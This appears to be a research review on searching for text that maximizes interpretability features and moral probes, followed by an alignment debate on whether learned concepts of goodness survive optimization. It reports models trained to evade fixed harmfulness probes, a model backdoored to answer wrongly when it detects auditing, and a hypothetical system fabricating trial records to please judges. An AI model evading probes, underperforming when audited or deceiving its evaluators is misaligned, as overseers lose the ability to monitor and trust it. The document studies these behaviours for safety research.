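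Another target was a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". The search showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate it more strongly than either phrase alone. Such combinations are hard to find in a dataset because people rarely write them. But across 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and many unrelated texts reached activations of up to 5. A single run against a moral probe would therefore be weak evidence of what the probe picks out.

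Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on 50 random directions at each of seven layers. Although these directions had no intended meaning, EPO found texts whose activations aligned with them more closely than those of any passage in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When they kept only texts with a cross-entropy below 6, EPO did about as well as the best ordinary passages. A high score doesn't show that a direction represents anything, even when the text is fairly fluent, as with CLIP and the random letters.

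### Does a fluency constraint make the text easier to interpret?

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain gibberish prompts as the result of a missing prior. Far more strings of tokens are gibberish than language, so a search that considers only the score will usually end in gibberish. The fluency constraint supplies the prior. For texts of a fixed length n, maximizing L is the same as maximizing

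p(t) · exp( n · f(t) / λ )

where p(t) is the probability of the text under the language model. A large λ keeps the search close to ordinary text, while a small one lets the score dominate.

One test compared several search methods by trying to recover questions from their answers, using 371 question-answer pairs. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) found prompts that made the answer more probable than the real question did, but the prompts were gibberish. With a fluency term added, GCG's prompts made the answers about as probable as the real questions did but were noticeably less fluent. Random sampling, which proposes small edits and accepts or rejects them at random in a way that favors probable and effective texts, produced the most fluent prompts but made the answers slightly less probable. The comparison was biased toward sampling because it started from fluent questions, while the other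 searches started from random tokens. For a moral probe, sampling would also show what high-scoring texts are typically like, instead of only the most extreme one.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench*, a set of 715 tasks for comparing such methods. They also checked whether cross-entropy matches human judgments of fluency. Five annotators rated 80 texts, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy, with more probable texts rated more fluent. Very low cross-entropy can also mean that a text repeats itself, so the researchers compared methods on texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

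Within that range, the text EPO found activated autoencoder features more strongly than the best examples from a large text collection in 95 percent of comparisons. EPO also corrected a mistaken impression of one feature, whose dataset examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities. EPO's text, which named famous people from the past, activated it more strongly. A search against a moral probe might similarly show that the probe responds to something broader than its training examples suggest.

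But the searches also took shortcuts. In the story tasks, the aim was to rewrite a sentence so that a model would continue the story with a chosen word. EPO inserted that word itself in 8 of the 20 stories that the researchers inspected. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the chosen word was "rash", meaning hasty, and EPO added a reference to shingles, which causes a skin rash. A search against a moral probe could likewise insert words such as "virtuous". Banning a few words would prevent the crudest cases but wouldn't stop a search from using other moral language.

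Graham and colleagues also ran EPO against a supervised linear probe. They had trained a model to answer questions incorrectly when a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it. When EPO optimized for wrong answers, it never found text resembling such a log. They then trained probes to detect the logs and had EPO optimize for the probe direction instead. The resulting texts came much closer to the real logs and made the model answer incorrectly almost every time. This is encouraging for moral probes, but an audit log is a much more concrete target than goodness, and the researchers could use the model's wrong answers to check independently that the texts worked like real logs, whereas the only equivalent check for goodness is readers' judgment.

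Optimized text can be interpretable without being fluent. In Cardoso and colleagues' study, three raters, one of them an author, judged texts optimized for 60 autoencoder features. For each feature, they saw an explanation of what it responds to, examples that activate it strongly, and three optimized texts in random order. They rated each text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). Among texts from plain GCG, which has no fluency constraint, those with higher activations tended to receive higher ratings (r = 0.645). Texts that activated a feature more than any dataset example did were nearly always interpretable. Adding a fluency constraint to GCG barely changed the ratings, and stronger constraints lowered the activations. The researchers' own method starts from texts that are probable under a language model and edits them in several ways. Its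 texts received significantly higher ratings.

The correlation suggests that some texts are unreadable because the search failed to find what the feature responds to. However, the raters knew what they were looking for, which can make a pattern seem clearer than it is. Autoencoder training favors features that respond to one kind of thing, whereas a moral probe combines whatever distinguishes its two labeled sets of examples. A very high probe score might therefore come from a mixture that makes little sense to a reader.

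Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested searches on a problem with a known answer. They instructed a language model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then used the searches to look for the instruction that made the same model most likely to produce those numbers. With enough data, the original instruction is provably the best solution, so a search has failed if the instructions it finds never mention the animal.

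Their own method, SALVE, begins by optimizing 128 vectors that stand in for the words of an instruction. These don't have to match real tokens, so ordinary gradient steps work. It then asks the model to repeat its instruction in words and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the four best versions at each step. These are the results for four animals, where lower is better for both the loss and the cross-entropy:

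| Search | Loss on the number sequences | Instructions naming the animal | Cross-entropy of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | Not applicable | 2.80 |
| No instruction | 0.523 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 11.70 |
| GCG with a fluency constraint | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 4.38 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 2.46 |

The fluency constraint made GCG's instructions more fluent but eliminated almost all of its progress, so the instructions worked hardly better than no instruction. If a search like this produced nonsense when optimizing against a moral probe, the cause could be the search rather than the probe.

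SALVE could also optimize a probe's score, but the text would partly reflect how the model puts vectors into words. A chat model might turn almost any vaguely favorable vector into a sentence about kindness and integrity. A linear probe's score also has no maximum, so researchers would have to limit how far the vectors could move from those of real words.

### Searches for what a model values

Some studies have come close to the missing experiment. For example, *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) derives a moral direction from the difference between virtue and vice, but uses it to steer a model's activations instead of searching for text.

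In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because they tested every one-token answer rather than searching for high-scoring ones, the top of the ranking doesn't depend on a starting point or a fluency constraint.

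For one reward model built on Gemma 2, the highest-scoring answers included "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". These are readable and recognizably good, and nobody had adversarially trained the model for this experiment. The lowest-scoring answers included words for killers and massacres, but also "pathologist" and a plain reference to Black people. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to certain identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful content. This pattern doesn't show up in the highest-scoring words, so anyone testing a moral probe should search for the lowest-scoring texts too.

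A single word also can't describe an act. "Love" may be a good answer to a question about great things, but a probe that gives it a high score might also give one to a cruel act done in the name of love.

Bukharin and colleagues adversarially trained reward models and also compared several attacks. An attack succeeded if it produced a response that the target model scored above average but a trusted reward model placed in the bottom 5 percent. On 128 prompts, a standard method that swaps synonyms never succeeded, while a language model trained to write such responses succeeded on every test prompt. A moral probe that withstands word swaps could likewise fail against a language model trained to fool it. But Bukharin and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial training made the highest-scoring responses more readable or morally better.

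### Training a model against its own probes

Optimization can also change the model that writes the text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from September, trains language models to produce responses that probes classify as harmless or honest. At each step, the model writes responses, the probes score the activations at every token, and training adjusts the model to reduce

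average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h)) + β · D

Here zₖ(h) is the score of probe k, which is positive when the probe detects harmfulness or dishonesty. The first term is zero once every score is −1 or lower. D measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary requests have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

When the probes were fixed, the models learned to evade them. For harmfulness, the probe term fell to zero, but the responses still averaged above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless responses had shifted together until both lay on the "harmless" side of the probe's boundary. A newly trained probe could still separate them.

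When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, harmful responses became much less common, and the model's performance on general tests stayed close to its original level. The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training.

The responses weren't necessarily good, though. The harmfulness experiments used one model that had lost its tendency to refuse and another that had never refused much. After training, at most 1 percent of responses were explicit refusals. Many changed the subject, only appeared to comply, or broke down into disordered text. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model's response described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The study's explanation is that a probe doesn't specify what a good response should look like.

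Training against dishonesty worked better. On a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several together. The responses stayed coherent and relevant, and the model often corrected a false premise in the request. Honesty may be easier because it limits how a response that addresses the question can satisfy the probe, whereas a response can be harmless by saying nothing useful.

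Newly trained probes could still detect both properties almost as well as before. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found a more limited version of this result in a model of about a billion parameters. Toxicity stayed easy to detect when training compared pairs of responses, but supervised fine-tuning with a probe penalty allowed partial evasion.

These results don't carry over directly to text searches. A text search leaves the model unchanged, so it can't shift the activations of all texts at once, as training against the fixed probes did. Updating a probe is also different from hardening it. The updates used the original labelled texts, so they adjusted the probe to changes in the model's activations but didn't train it to recognize a recipe as a poor answer to a dangerous request. Still, as the recipe shows, a search against a moral probe might find text with nothing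 objectionable in it and little that is good.

### A test that would answer the question

A direct test would compare ordinary and hardened probes, each under weak and strong fluency constraints. Both kinds of probe would read the same layer of the same language model and learn from the same descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Researchers could harden probes with balanced training, which adds paraphrases that keep a description's label and small edits that reverse it. They should train several probes of each kind on resampled data, because resampling alone can noticeably change a probe's direction.

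A second version of the experiment would harden the language model too, since adversarial training in the vision experiments changed the whole network.

The constraint has to be equally strong for both probes. If hardening halves the length of a probe's weight vector without changing its direction, all score differences are halved too, and λ = 1 constrains the search as much as λ = 2 did before. The hardened probe's texts would then look more fluent simply because its scores are smaller. To prevent this, researchers could rescale the probes' scores to have the same spread on ordinary texts. They could then compare texts in the same range of cross-entropy, allowing values up to about 9 for the weak constraint and 5 for the strong one. Each text should have around 40 tokens, enough to describe an act and the people it affects.

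Two controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Random labels.** Researchers would shuffle the labels, train and harden probes on them, and run the same searches. Any goodness that readers find in these texts comes from the language model, the constraint or the readers' own expectations.
- **A known answer.** Another set of probes would learn whether anyone in a text boards a boat, using training data in which most of the boat trips take place in sunshine. If the optimized texts contain boats, the search works and the probe has learned the intended concept. If they contain sunshine but no boats, the probe has learned the wrong one. If they contain neither, the search may be too weak to reveal anything about a moral probe.

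Researchers should start the searches from many different texts and include at least one method in which a language model writes the candidates. They should also report how each text's score compares with the scores of ordinary texts, since Cardoso and colleagues found that low-scoring results were often uninterpretable.

Readers would see the texts in random order, mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing the purpose of the experiment or where any text came from. They would write down what each text is about, then rate the conduct it describes as good, bad or neither, or say that the text makes no sense. Later, they would judge the same conduct again after considering who it affects, what those people agreed to and which facts are missing. If hardening raised the share of readable texts from 40 to 60 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 100 independent texts in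 each combination. Texts from the same probe tend to resemble each other, so the experiment would need more than that.

The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Under the weak constraint, only the hardened probe's texts are readable, and readers still judge the conduct good after reflection | Hardening helps in text much as it does in images, and the probe responds to something close to goodness |
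| Both probes' texts are readable only under the strong constraint, and readers rate them about equally | The readability comes from the constraint, and hardening added little |
| The hardened probe's texts look better on first reading but no better after reflection | Hardening favored tone or social approval, which produces fluent moralizing |
| Readers say the texts are about morality but don't judge the conduct good | The probe picks out moral subject matter or vocabulary |
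| The hardened probe's texts score very high but remain unreadable, while the search succeeds on boats | The probe responds to patterns that readers can't see |
| Texts for random labels receive similar ratings | The ratings say little about the moral probe |
| The search fails on boats | The experiment can't distinguish a bad probe from a weak search |

Fluent moralizing would be the easiest result to mistake for success, because a reader who asked only whether a text sounds good would accept it. One invented example reads, "Guided by love, he signed the papers while his mother slept, sparing her the burden of a painful choice." The sentence is readable and warm, and the son may seem considerate at first, but he has made an important decision for his mother that she could have made herself. An even emptier text might praise a woman for acting with courage and compassion without saying what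 she did.

If a linear probe is hardened without changing the language model, the second result in the table seems most likely. Hardening can rotate the probe's direction, which may change what the optimized texts are about, but the search still uses the same model and the same noisy gradients. Hardening the model as well makes the first result more likely, though it would still depend on whether the perturbation set preserved distinctions such as consent.

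## Does a safe AI system need a concept of goodness that survives maximization?

Searching for the text that maximizes a moral probe's score tests the probe. An AI system that chose its actions by maximizing a learned score for goodness would run the same kind of search with real consequences, and it might act on an error in the score that no ordinary case had revealed. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about whether training can remove such errors and whether anyone needs to build a system that searches this way.

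### Learned faces have noses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, because if a powerful system pursued a description of it that left out a single component, the resulting future could be worthless. For example, a system that valued good experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

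Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that this shows only what happens when a component is missing altogether. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical, but image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Grace shows eight generated faces, not specially selected, though she admits to having once seen a face made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but systems that learn from many examples tend to make smaller mistakes.

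Grace also argues that small mistakes may be tolerable. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. A range of values is therefore acceptable, and a system's values only need to be close enough to those people tried to teach it. More training data should bring them closer. Grace makes an exception for a system that pretends to have the intended goals during training, because its real goals could be almost anything.

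Face generators have improved since then. ANU Reporter's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes a test in which 125 people, 36 of them exceptionally good at recognizing faces, judged whether faces were real or generated. The researchers concluded that faces from the most advanced generators are no longer easy to detect. They removed images with obvious flaws before the test, so it doesn't measure how often a generator still produces green goo.

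A generator can also be biased without leaving anything out. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues investigate why people perceive AI faces as more real than human ones, and point out that developers train generators disproportionately on White faces, which may make White AI faces especially realistic. Similarly, a system that learned values from text might favor the opinions people write down most often, and looking for a missing component wouldn't reveal this bias.

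### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, was not persuaded by the generated faces and said "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Generators produce typical faces, but a system that maximizes a score looks for an extreme case.

Some readers replied that a generator's most typical face looks ordinary. The generator behind Grace's examples turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The numbers come from a normal distribution, so the probability density of a list is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which is highest when every number is zero. When one reader entered all zeros, the generator produced an ordinary human face.

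This answers a different question well, but a planner searching for the best outcome gains little from finding the most typical one. Another commenter compared this to writing an excellent essay. The most probable essay under a language model is a single word or, after adjusting for length, the same word repeated to the end.

The generator's training also involves a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. The discriminator is closer to what Soares had in mind because it scores pictures instead of producing them. People on both sides expected maximizing its score to produce something horrifying. Grace's defenders replied that nobody uses generators that way.

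Experiments with image classifiers partly answer Soares. His suspicion is correct for ordinary classifiers. Robust classifiers do better, but most of the searches that gave recognizable images started from photographs or blurry seeds and limited how much the image could change. Without that help, even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested gave recognizable images for only some classes. A learned score can therefore survive a limited search, but these experiments don't show that it would survive an unlimited one.

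Some of Grace's defenders proposed that an AI system could plan in the way that diffusion models generate images. Such a system would combine a model of realistic plans with a classifier that judges whether a plan is good, and choose a plan x with probability proportional to

p(x) · p(good | x)ˢ

where p(x) is the plan's probability under the model of realistic plans and s sets the influence of the classifier. As a toy example, suppose an ordinary plan has p(x) = 10⁻² and the classifier gives it a 50 percent chance of being good. A bizarre plan has p(x) = 10⁻¹² but fools the classifier into near certainty. With s = 1, the system is five billion times as likely to choose the ordinary plan. Each increase of 1 in s doubles the bizarre plan's relative chances, so it overtakes the ordinary plan at about s = 33.

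One supporter of this design reported that increasing the classifier's influence, s, in existing diffusion planners produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Keeping s low protects against errors in the classifier, but it also keeps the system close to what people have already done. A commenter who sided with Soares predicted that guiding a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces, if it produced any. Plans for something new would have the same problem, and the best futures may look strange to us today.

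### Recognizing a good future

Nearly everyone agrees on whether a picture shows a face, so an image generator's mistakes are easy to see. People agree much less on whether a future is good, and one that looks wonderful to those judging it could still be terrible.

In research on generated faces, people can easily see that a generated face is a face, but they have trouble telling whether it belongs to a real person, because that depends on where the picture came from. Whether a plan is good likewise depends on facts its description may leave out, such as its side effects and what the people involved agreed to.

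More careful judges would help only up to a point, because a system that optimizes for their approval may find it easier to produce a bad result that looks good than a good one. For example, a system asked to cure a disease might fabricate convincing trial records if that were easier than finding a cure. The judges' approval would be a safe target only if deceiving them were at least as hard as doing the task.

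Others object that the argument over faces misses the main problem. They expect a highly capable AI system to understand human values just as it understands chemistry, but worry that it won't act on them. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, raises the same worry.

### Can adversarial training remove the errors?

In 2018 Yudkowsky debated this question with Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI. Yudkowsky expected classifiers trained by gradient descent to contain "squiggles", places where the learned boundary departs from the intended one, so that an input can look typical of the training data and still get the wrong label. He thought that a powerful intelligence would be able to find such inputs, and that no realistic amount of additional computing power would eliminate the squiggles. As evidence, he pointed to the long struggle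 to make generative adversarial networks work reliably. He argued that if training reproduced its target as faithfully as Christiano hoped, these networks should have been stable within six months of their invention.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes Christiano's reply that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. Christiano expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite. Mądry and colleagues' small networks failed under adversarial training, which fits this view, and robust accuracy has risen considerably since their work. But these results concern tiny changes to small images, and a powerful planner could change far more than that.

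Christiano also needed less from training than Yudkowsky assumed. He thought a safe system wouldn't have to reproduce human judgment exactly, as long as people could recover from its mistakes. It could leave a wide safety margin and reject many harmless plans. Suppose all disastrous plans deserve scores below 0, and the system accepts any plan that a classifier scores above 4. The system is safe if the classifier never overrates a disastrous plan by more than 4 points. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan has no such protection once a disastrous plan can outscore the best acceptable one.

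One participant doubted that avoiding catastrophes could be separated from the rest of a system's reasoning. In a project as large as preventing a nuclear war, many small decisions could share the same error and together cause a disaster. A catastrophe classifier might therefore have to be reliable across most of what the system does.

In an essay, Davis looks back at the exchange from 2024 and finds some support for Christiano. Davis describes an adversarially trained digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues attacked with increasingly large changes. Its accuracy held up until the changes reached an L2 distance of about 4. By then, the attack was making changes people would recognize, such as removing part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 4 or a 7. Gaziv and colleagues later found that attacks on robust classifiers of photographs change people's answers too. Davis takes this as a clue that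 adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods may eliminate them.

Davis illustrates the geometry with an experiment on points from two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet most axes of its ellipsoidal boundary were wrong, so it had to misclassify some points on the spheres. Random testing would almost never have found them. A person could notice much sooner that every point is either 1 or 1.3 from the center.

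The commenters on the essay were divided. One cited a vision model with 22 billion parameters that relied on shape instead of texture 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people, which suggests that larger models may see more like people do. Another, who raised the objection about attacks and labels, thought that adversarial training merely treats symptoms. Davis relied on results that were more favorable than the later evidence that robust classifiers can still draw category boundaries unlike people's.

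Another objection is that plans may be harder to classify than pictures. One commenter argued that a tiny change to a business plan can completely change its outcome, so no smooth boundary separates successful plans from unsuccessful ones. Davis replied that a classifier can learn a boundary that isn't smooth, and that the worry is about classifiers that work on normal plans and fail on artificial ones. The commenter also gave the example of Bitcoin, where it is easy to say that earning the reward for the next block would be good but very hard to find the number that earns it. Even a system with a perfect concept of a good outcome would have to predict which plan leads there, and a search could still exploit errors in those predictions.

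In a 2024 post, the vision researcher Stanislav Fort describes adversarial examples as a small version of the alignment problem. People can't write down their values or how they recognize a tortoise, so they teach machines both through examples. The machines match human judgment on average, but they have failures that are too rare to turn up by chance yet easy to find by searching. Fort expects any solution to alignment to solve adversarial robustness in vision as well. The post also quotes Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on adversarial attacks, who warned "You all have a harder problem. And less time" at an AI safety workshop after a decade of largely unsuccessful work on such attacks.

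Vision classifiers have been hard to make robust, which is a reason to expect difficulty with moral classifiers too, and Fort's own defense turned out to be much weaker than it first appeared. But researchers have to solve the problem in vision first only if a safe AI system needs a classifier that no search can fool. Fort believes that small changes can't mislead people as they mislead machines, yet participants in a study by Gaziv and colleagues often misjudged pictures after fairly modest changes. If people can have decent values even though their judgments can be manipulated, a safe AI system may not need perfect robustness either.

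### Systems that do not maximize a score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, developed this idea in a series of essays in 2022. Many proposals for safe AI combine an actor that suggests plans with a grader that scores them. If the actor's only goal is a high score, it will look for any plan that fools the grader. Turner considers it hopeless to build a grader that no plan can fool, and concludes that nobody should build a system that needs one.

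Part of the problem is the optimizer's curse. When a grader makes random errors, it probably overrates the plan it scores highest. Suppose all plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The grader will overrate the winner by an average of 0.85 with three plans, about 4.9 with a million, and about 9.3 with 10²⁰, the number of possible plans with ten options at each of 20 steps. With errors of this kind, even an enormous search does limited damage. Turner's argument therefore depends on plans that produce errors far outside the normal range, for example by manipulating the person who grades them. Adversarial examples make it plausible that such plans exist.

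Turner illustrates the alternative with two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares only about how highly she would rate his plans. He notices that she gives higher ratings to plans that keep her near the gym, because she has a crush on the gym teacher. As he gets smarter, he discovers that writing strange symbols on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The other child cares about working hard. He also compares plans, but he has no reason to look for ones his mother would overrate.

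Turner's *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions that operate in certain contexts. A person who likes candy will tend to get it in many situations, even if the liking would give absurd results in others. The person's values direct the search for plans, so the search isn't aimed at finding flaws in those values. A considerate man who knows that he becomes violent in a particular vacation home can decide to stay away from it. Turner expects a reflective AI system to similarly avoid situations that would corrupt its values.

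Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agrees that a system devoted to pleasing a flawed grader would be dangerous. But he doesn't think giving a system its own values avoids the problem, because training might instill slightly wrong ones. Suppose developers want a system to value diamonds but mistakenly reward it for placing a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. It may learn to value pictures of diamonds and then pursue them effectively. Similarly, the hardworking child might have learned to value difficulty itself, and so keep choosing harder courses even as his grades get worse.

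Shah also thinks a grader could be good enough without being perfect. It could examine both a plan and the reasoning behind it, and developers could improve it as the actor becomes more capable. Turner replies that a system with slightly wrong values may still do mostly good things, but that one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin a system that searches for the highest grade. Shah's example of the pictures suggests that wrong values are tolerable only up to a point, because a system can pursue a wrong value just as hard as a high grade.

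Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform safe AI, at first thought Turner was objecting to simple graders that never change. He argued that a grader that compared each plan with a billion learned patterns could lose a few of them without much harm, so tolerance for flaws isn't unique to Turner's approach. He also argued that the programmer and the system would still be in conflict. A programmer who wants diamonds may build a system whose idea of a diamond is slightly different. If the system then finds an unusual way to make what it counts as diamonds, the programmer would consider this a loophole, even though it is a clever solution by the system's standards. After the two talked further, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that the objection was to systems whose main or only goal is a high grade, which doesn't include someone who compares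 five plans for a day out and chooses the one that sounds most fun.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pointed out in the discussion that people have the kind of values Turner describes and still talk themselves into cults and harmful ideologies. An AI system as capable as a society might have to consider as many ideas as a society does, and would come across dangerous ones even without looking for them. Turner replied that most of these cases involve people trying to persuade others, and that a smart system would want to avoid being misled. But this desire wouldn't help it recognize a dangerous idea that it found convincing.

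How robust a moral probe needs to be depends on what is optimizing against it. If an AI system chose plans by maximizing the probe's score, the probe would be the kind of grader Turner warns about. Turner doesn't object to using graders during training, but training can also exploit their errors. In the September 2026 study of training against probes, models learned to evade fixed probes for harmfulness, even though the method doesn't require a model to have a goal of fooling them. This supports Shah's argument that errors in a grader can become errors in the values that training instills.

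Using a probe only to check finished models puts much less optimization pressure on it. If developers trained 20 equally good models and released the one with the best score, random errors would inflate that score by about 1.9 standard deviations on average. A probe could be reliable enough for this purpose and still fail as a planner's objective.
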